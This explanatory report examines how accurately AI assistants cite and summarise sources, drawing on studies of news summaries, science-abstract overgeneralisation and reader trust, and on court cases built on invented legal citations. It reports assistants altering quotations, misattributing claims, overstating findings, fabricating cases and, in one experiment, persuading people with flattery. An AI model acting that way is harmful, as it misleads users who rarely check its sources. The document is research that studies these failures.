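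The rule is defensible, because writers do use one reference for several sentences, and without the rule a model could avoid failures by leaving its doubtful sentences uncited. But the score then mixes bad citations with missing ones. The program also checks each citation separately, so if two pages support a sentence only when read together, both can fail.

In the invented answer about the Marley museum, the sentence about the ribbon has no link, so it inherits the two from the next sentence, which makes nine pairs of sentence and page instead of seven. If the newspaper report mentions the ribbon, three pairs pass: the biography with the first sentence, and the newspaper report with each of the last two. The tour guide and the obituary now fail on the second sentence because each lacks a detail. The Fact Check score is 3/9 = 33%, while Liu and colleagues' method gave the same answer a precision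 of 57%. So a score of 39% to 77% doesn't mean that 23% to 61% of a model's links are bad in the ordinary sense.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same rules applied to every model. But a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph will score lower than one that links every sentence, regardless of how good its research is. Onweller and colleagues report reviewing 50 to 100 of the Fact Check judge's verdicts while adjusting it, but not how often it agreed with people. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. No whole number out of 130 gives the 83.3% success rate reported for Claude Haiku 4.5 at producing a cited report, but every success rate in the paper fits 30 questions per model.

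Onweller and colleagues tested two models under seven limits on the number of tool calls, ranging from 2 to 150. A tool call is a single use of a tool such as web search. The table gives the Fact Check scores at five of these limits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

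Onweller and colleagues report this as an average fall of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points, averaged from a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. They attribute the fall to information overload, arguing that a model given more pages is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one.

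Overload is a plausible explanation, but the scoring could produce some of the same pattern. A model that searches more may write longer reports with more uncited sentences before each link, and each extra uncited sentence is another chance to score zero. It may also take more specific facts from beyond the first 5,000 characters of long pages. The paper gives neither the length of the reports nor the number of sentences per link, so readers can't separate these effects from overload.

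The samples also look small. Claude's results at 50 calls, 98.0% for working links and 61.2% for Fact Check, match 48 and 30 out of 49. With samples that small, the difference between 61.2% and 57.9% isn't meaningful, though Claude's decline over the whole range is probably real. GPT-5.4's decline is much too large to be chance, but more than half of it comes between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100 calls, its score dropped by less than 9 points.

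## What summarising does to a source

An answer can mislead even when it links to a real page on the right subject and its numbers appear there. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied, in part, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which implies a share of 11%. Both numbers are in the cited article, but 219 is the number of disasters that researchers recorded. They had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

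The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, journalists graded chatbots' answers about the news.

### How a faithful-looking summary goes wrong

A summary has to leave things out, and a sentence usually reads just as well without the words that qualify it. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Microsoft's Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted, but Copilot left out the attribution and presented it as fact.

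Assistants also credited opinions to the wrong people. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" argued that Viktor Orbán had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. SVT had reported such criticism but hadn't made it.

Omitting a source's date can be as harmful as omitting a name. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. This answer could well pass a check of whether the cited page supports it, because the claim was presumably true when the BBC published the article.

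Combining pages can produce a claim that appears in none of them. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, found that assistants often mixed articles from different stages of a developing story. In another case, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, Trudeau had called it "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT seems to have combined Trudeau's word "stupid" with the reporters' words "trade war" and put the whole phrase in quotation marks.

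Some altered quotations keep roughly the same meaning. The BBC quoted Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union, as objecting to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Other alterations change the meaning. The German broadcaster ZDF had reported the European Parliament's position on Turkey, that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's quotation, the criteria "remain unmet", which is a different complaint.

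Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. A model can paraphrase a source inside quotation marks. This can't happen when ordinary code copies the passage, as in Anthropic's citation feature.

Even a summary that keeps the qualification can put it too late. NPR reports that Meta AI, asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never reported it, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, which it repeated at the end.

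### Research findings stated too broadly

Scientific papers include details that limit their findings, such as who took part and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep these details when summarising. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from general science journals, such as Nature, and half from medical journals.

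A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the people studied to a category | Over 26 weeks, two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients |
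| From past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of early heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From finding to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

The researchers gave the newer models only the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many of the 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion, for the four newer models that received both a plain request and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

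| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% for the last three models comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already general. DeepSeek's plain summaries give 46 − 20 = 26, and Llama's "accurate" ones give 93 − 20 = 73.

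Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made every model they tried it on, except Claude, more likely to overgeneralise. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Many chatbots don't let users change it.

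The overall score may mostly reflect tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense under every prompt. This makes sense because they define a statement about a whole category as one in the present tense. The change of tense is fairly harmless for the coffee study. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because it drops the dose, duration and comparison with a placebo, and adds that the drug is safe. Both summaries count the same in the score, so it shows that models broaden their wording but not how often a reader would come away with a false belief.

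Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' conclusions were significantly more general than those of the original articles, while the experts' were not. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The paper's abstract overstates this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, the odds would be 30/70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or a probability of 68%, which is a little over twice as likely.

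The 4.85 figure also combines results from very different models. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on the models of 2026. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives some reason to expect the problem to persist. It compares how lay people, scientists and language models interpret broad scientific claims, and suggests that models may be less sceptical of such claims than people are. Models also learn from a literature that under-reports studies that found no effect, and they may not correct for this as experts do when they summarise several studies.

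### The broadcasters' test

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They all asked the same 30 questions, translated into 14 languages, and some added their own, which produced more than 3,000 responses. The main results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. They rated each criterion as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The headline figure includes every answer with a significant issue on at least one criterion.

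By that standard, 45% of answers failed. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Including answers with "some issues" raises the total to 81%.

Whether a fault counted as significant was partly a matter of judgement. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, when they had begun while the appeal was under way. A BBC journalist called this "materially unfair" to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. A newsroom has good reason to be this strict, though many readers wouldn't have minded the error. The project team tried to get all the broadcasters to apply the scale in the same way, but the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%. Differences in strictness probably explain some of that range, along with real differences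 between languages.

Gemini also raised the overall rates substantially. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%, and the rate of sourcing issues would fall from 31% to 18%. Accuracy hardly differed between the assistants.

The EBU suggests that the wording of the questions may have prompted some of Gemini's failures. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with a phrase such as "according to CBC News" and then linked to another outlet or to nothing. Journalists noted unsupported credits of this kind in 54% of its answers. The sourcing figure also includes every answer without a direct link, so it isn't comparable with the citation-support rates in the audits of AI Overviews.

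An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024. In the BBC's part of the new study, the figure was 37% of 237 answers. That is probably a real improvement, and it came even though the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Cases of opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

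The EBU also published a toolkit for developers, with a checklist for good answers and a catalogue of errors. The errors include invented links, false claims that a broadcaster has no coverage of a subject, and an over-confident tone. Refusing to answer a legitimate news question is also listed as an error, so a developer can't avoid errors by making an assistant decline every difficult question.

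### What later tests measured

The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the assistants had changed a good deal. About 10% of people surveyed for the Reuters Institute now use chatbots for news.

Newer systems do well on single facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. Four answered more than 90% correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, but it had also written the questions. GPT-5 scored 85%. In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%.

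More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page. When the chatbots found it, they almost always gave the right answer. This suggests that plain misreading is now fairly rare, but questions about details such as the site of peace talks or the number of prisoners moved don't test whether a summary keeps the source's qualifications. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored 19% to 70% when the questions contained a subtle error, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

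Forum AI, a start-up, got a less favourable result when it put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The 36% can't be compared with the EBU's 20% to show a decline in accuracy, because Forum AI counted any factual error, whereas the EBU's journalists counted only those they judged significant. Nobody appears to have repeated the EBU's grading on newer systems, so it isn't known whether the 45% has fallen.

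### Compared with what people write

The EBU study has no human baseline. If the same journalists had graded short answers by reporters at other outlets, without knowing who wrote them, they would surely have found significant issues in some of those too.

Scientists also generalise their findings. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical abstracts. A model can therefore repeat an abstract faithfully and still overstate the study. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The test covered one model and a few journals from one publisher, but the problem matters for search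 because the abstract is often the only part of a paper outside the paywall.

Good human summaries still seem to be better than models'. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from science news to European laws. Crowd workers, who didn't know which was which, ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence.

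Earlier studies had found that models summarised as well as people or better. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that asking people which summary they prefer overall favours fluent writing. That can't fully explain the different results, because their own crowd workers also preferred the human summaries overall. The documents or the quality of the human summaries may have differed as well.

They also found that scores depend on what the checker accepts as evidence. On science news, human summaries scored below the models' average when the checker accepted only the original document, but their scores recovered when it could look claims up elsewhere. The human writers had added true background that was not in the source. A strict test of faithfulness counts such additions as errors, although they may be what a lay reader needs.

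For specialists, the gap between expert and AI summaries may lie in interpretation. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors gave expert and AI summaries on 10 questions only slightly different ratings, but in written comments they identified larger weaknesses in the AI summaries' clinical relevance and depth.

Without a chatbot, few patients would read a digest written by specialists. They would be more likely to see a news story, perhaps based on a press release from a university with a reason to make its research sound important. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that journalists and press officers may overgeneralise more than the experts at Journal Watch, but they didn't test this. NPR's test compared chatbots with ordinary search results for news, and the chatbots did better. Someone who would have relied on the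 first page of results may be better off with a chatbot, at least when the story is false. The test didn't compare chatbots with a good newspaper.

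## Why readers take a fluent answer for checked knowledge

Nobody has time to check everything they read, so people mostly judge a statement by how smoothly it reads, how long and detailed it is, how sure the writer sounds, and whether it has references. Clark and colleagues suggest that people judge a chatbot's answers much as they respond to signals of authority in a human speaker.

In human writing, fluency, exact detail, a confident tone and references are fairly reliable signs of knowledge, because each is harder or riskier to produce without knowing the subject. A writer who knows little about Bob Marley's museum will struggle to fill a page about it, and the page will probably read badly. One who writes that the prime minister cut the ribbon on 11 May 1986 has probably seen a newspaper from that week, because few people would dare to invent an exact date. Writers who sound confident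 risk their reputations if they are wrong. References take hours to find, and a scholar who makes them up may lose a job. Con artists can fake all of these signs, but doing so is hard work and most people don't try.

Length, exact dates, and the tone and layout of expert writing are useful signs of knowledge only if they are harder to produce without it. A language model can produce all of them just as easily whether or not it has learned the fact in question.

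Training probably strengthens the effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and that people tend to prefer longer answers. Models therefore learn to explain themselves at length even when nobody asked them to.

### How much a reader can tell from the text

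*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can spot a wrong answer from its wording. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared those estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, a figure chatbots don't normally display.

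In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the prose.

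People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall.

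In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People correctly sorted 54% of pairs of right and wrong answers with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version.

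Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
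|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Even so, more than two-thirds of people shown sources agreed with Theta when it was wrong.

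Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with these three explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other wrong ones. With so few examples, some of that gap may come from differences between the questions.

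### References that few people open

Kim and colleagues used real and mostly accurate sources. Other researchers have tested what happens when the references are bad.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Adding one citation therefore raised trust slightly, and adding five raised it only a little more.

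Some participants got links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. In the paper's analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The remaining gain of about 0.13 is small enough to be chance, so it does not clearly support the paper's claim that even random citations raised trust. Participants seem to have noticed some of the irrelevant links.

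Li and Aral (2025) provide better evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 US adults and found that adding references made people trust the text more and made them more willing to share it. Invented or broken references had as much effect as valid ones. The two experiments' results may differ because an invented link can look relevant to the answer, while a random link to a page about something else is easy to spot.

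People choosing between assistants also seem to count irrelevant citations in a response's favor. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users put a question to two unnamed assistants with search and voted for the better response. Across 12,652 votes, longer responses and those with more citations tended to win. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

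Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. A response that led its rival by one standard deviation in either kind would win about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and responses with many citations may have been better in other ways. Only a fifth of the questions were requests for a fact, so voters were often choosing between pieces of advice or analysis. But if developers tune their assistants to win such votes, they have as much reason to add irrelevant links as relevant ones.

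This would matter less if people opened the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. The next table shows their result alongside those of the two experiments that recorded whether participants checked.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
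|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source during a paid quiz | 26% of responses with sources |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 10% of answers with citations |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview, in ordinary browsing | 1% of visits |

People in experiments know they are being studied, so they probably check more than usual. Habits also vary. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could.

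The 1% figure may be somewhat low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the search pages in April, after the searches had taken place, and recorded at most three links from each overview, so they would have missed clicks on any others. They also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. That gap remained after they allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but browsing records alone can't prove that the overviews caused it.

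*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 people in the United States, recruited in January 2026, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed.

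When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom the extension hid it. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview visible and 54% with it hidden. The groups did not differ on searches that triggered no overview, so the overviews must have caused the difference. In July, Agarwal (2026) revised the figures slightly upward, with clicks falling by 39.8%.

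The experiment recorded far more clicking than the Pew data, whether or not an overview appeared. Agarwal and Sen studied active desktop users and counted every click after a search, while Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page each person visited. Neither study shows why people clicked, and many of those clicks must have been to shop or read further rather than to check a claim.

In the experiment, more than half of these searches ended without a click even when no AI Overview appeared. Readers were already taking answers from the snippets under the links, or giving up. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of all US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside website.

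### Why an unopened citation still persuades

Readers of published work can sensibly rely on references they never open. Suppose 1% of readers check a given reference. A magazine article with 10,000 readers then gets about 100 checks, and one letter to the editor can expose a false citation. The author knows this and takes care, so the other 9,900 readers benefit from checks they didn't make.

A chatbot's answer may have only one reader. If that reader has a 1% chance of checking its citations, there is a 99% chance that nobody ever will. A reader who does find a bad link has no way to warn others, because the next person to ask may get a different answer. The citations look the same as those in a magazine, but they don't have the many potential checkers who made the magazine's citations worth trusting.

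Ding and colleagues offer a more psychological explanation, that a link looks like an endorsement. If an answer names a hospital or a newspaper, the hospital or newspaper seems to agree with it. The name is also the only part of a citation that a reader can judge without clicking. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible, on average, than the other results on the first page. But a website's credibility was almost unrelated to whether the cited page supported the overview's claims, so a respectable name is poor evidence of support.

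### Whether people learn from an assistant's errors

People might be expected to lose trust in an assistant that keeps misleading them. They do, if somebody tells them about the errors.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discuss five of them with an assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the correct option always, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, participants followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which wasn't a meaningful difference.

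The task was hard. In a trial run, students got 47% of the two-option questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and the rules forbade looking anything up. The researchers had also instructed the assistant to argue for false answers, which ordinary chatbots don't do on purpose. Still, people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they often can't recognise a wrong answer. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

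Everyday use gives readers little evidence of an assistant's errors. If 9% of answers are wrong and a reader checks one in a hundred, the reader will catch an error about once in 1,100 answers. After a year of daily use, that person may sincerely report that the assistant has never been wrong. Some mistakes come to light, as when a judge can't find a case a lawyer cited, but a wrong date mentioned over dinner usually goes uncorrected.

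Not everyone who notices errors becomes more careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 31% of respondents reported a significant loss of trust after encountering hallucinations, 20% reported a minor loss, and 49% reported no change. Some of the 49% may have been wary already, since only 3% of respondents expressed unrestricted trust. Many said their trust depended on the stakes. These answers are self-reported and may not match behavior. One respondent who had become "a bit suspicious" was using ChatGPT as much as before.

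Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may lower trust, or people may check the answers they already doubt. The second explanation fits better with their finding that people who looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

Li and Aral showed people identical text as either an AI answer or ordinary search results, and people trusted it less when they believed AI had written it. Jones and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. But the advisers in that experiment wrote their own arguments, and the AI's may have been persuasive enough to outweigh any prejudice against the label. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

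### What happens when an assistant expresses doubt

If a model told readers when it was unsure, they could take that into account. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure".

The researchers then picked out the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers were reanalyzing existing ratings, not testing a working product. Matching the wording to the probability helps only if the model is well calibrated, which a finished assistant may not be.

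Li and Aral got a less encouraging result with coloured highlighting. They marked uncertain passages in orange and, in one version, confident passages in green. Highlighting confidence levels lowered people's trust, which the paper describes as happening "whether that confidence is high or low". But everyone who saw green also saw orange, so the experiment doesn't show that marking high confidence lowers trust. It also measured only how much people trusted the text, so it doesn't show that the loss of trust was a mistake. Less trust is a good thing if the orange passages are more often wrong. Developers still have a commercial reason to dislike the result, because an assistant that admits doubt will look worse than one that doesn't.

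### How much trust an answer deserves

People who don't know a subject can still do better with an assistant than without one. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Without help, people who don't know these subjects do little better than the 25% they would get by guessing. With GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, participants scored 51%. They mostly copied the model's answers, which roughly doubled their score. When they overruled either of the two models tested, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

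Theta, the assistant in Kim and colleagues' experiment, was right only half the time, and no current chatbot is that bad on ordinary questions. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, those who saw both an explanation and sources would have got 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74% of the questions right, compared with 69% for sources alone and 63% for a bare answer. Copying every answer would have got them 90%, while people without any help got fewer than half right in a pilot study. Explanations mislead people when an answer is wrong, but with an accurate assistant they do more good than harm.

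*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary search when the model was correct. But *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that models helped people check claims except when the models were convincingly wrong. People's confidence in their wrong judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

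Trust in an answer is warranted when it matches how often answers of that kind are true. Oumi found that AI Overviews answered 91% of its short factual questions correctly, so about 91% confidence in such an answer is warranted. That figure doesn't apply to expert-level questions or to long answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

A feature of the answer should raise or lower that 91% only if right and wrong answers differ in how often they have it. If all answers have links, a link changes nothing. A contradiction is much more useful. In Kim and colleagues' materials, a quarter of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves and none of the right ones did. If the same were true of 1,000 overviews, 910 of them right and 90 wrong, a careful reader would reject about 22 of the wrong ones for contradicting themselves. Of the rest, 93% would be right, but the reader would still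 accept about 68 wrong answers that looked just like the right ones.

Whether to act on an answer with a 9% chance of being wrong without checking it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People who opened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute longer on the question. If a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 minutes, so checking is hardly worth it. If it would waste an eight-hour day, the expected loss is 43 minutes, and a one-minute check saves more time than it takes even if it catches only one error in 40.

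## Law: invented cases and misdescribed real ones

Hardly anyone opens the links under a chatbot's answer, but opposing lawyers read a legal brief to find fault with it. Lawyers argue largely by citing authority, which means pointing to a statute or an earlier court decision and telling the judge what it established. A citation also gives the source's location. For example, "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" means page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement, a set of US court decisions, and anyone with the book or a database can look there. The opposing lawyer gains a good deal by finding a different case there, or nothing. Judges also have reason to check, because their decisions may become authority for later cases.

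A model can make up a case citation as easily as a journal reference. Fake citations that a peer reviewer would miss are often discovered in court.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known example is Mata v. Avianca, in which lawyers in New York filed nonexistent decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had generated. On 22 June 2023, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found bad faith because the two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days earlier, in Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, about fake citations from a person without a lawyer.

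One of the invented decisions in Mata was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Castel attached a copy to his opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then added the full text of the fake case, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Lawyers use these databases to check whether a case exists. The publishers removed the text within days.

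### R v J, a case that does not exist

A more recent example comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. In R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), a boy challenged the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting him for allegedly raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven.

A senior Crown prosecutor had made that decision on 21 April 2026, and her written record of it refers three times to "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529", supposedly a Court of Appeal judgment. Both sides later agreed that no such judgment exists. In a witness statement on 15 October, five days before the hearing, the prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had meant R v JTB, a House of Lords decision from 2009. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the boy's lawyers then asked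 to add a ground to their challenge. They argued that the legal propositions in the record weren't in R v JTB either, went against CPS guidance and were wrong in law.

Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall ruled on 29 October. They called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, which depended on whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, whichever case she had credited them to. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. They refused the new ground as unarguable and dismissed the whole challenge.

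This seems right for the boy's challenge, because a bad reference doesn't make a correct rule of law wrong. But the judges could separate the rule from the reference only because they and the barristers knew how to work out the law themselves. A defendant without a lawyer would have had much more trouble.

The court made no finding about where R v J came from. According to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026), the judgment does not mention AI. The suggestion that AI was involved comes from the Guardian, which reported on 3 November that the prosecutor may have found R v J in an AI summary returned by a web search. The CPS blamed legal research on the internet for the error and told the newspaper that one lesson of its internal review was to use trusted sources for case law. Its reply is consistent with the Guardian's account but doesn't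 confirm it, because an ordinary web page can also contain a false citation.

If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use AI, since such summaries appear without being requested. CPS policy since June 2025 has been that a qualified and trained person should check AI output, but staff can follow it only if they recognise that the output came from AI.

AI was clearly used in an earlier CPS case. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition appeal in which the CPS relied on two authorities that AI had invented. Law Gazette (2026) reports that they first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition and that a junior barrister repeated both in a later document. The errors came to light before the hearing, but by then the barrister had already copied them from the CPS.

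### What the trackers count

The best-known list of such cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 149 by early June 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a count of 2,203 on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026.

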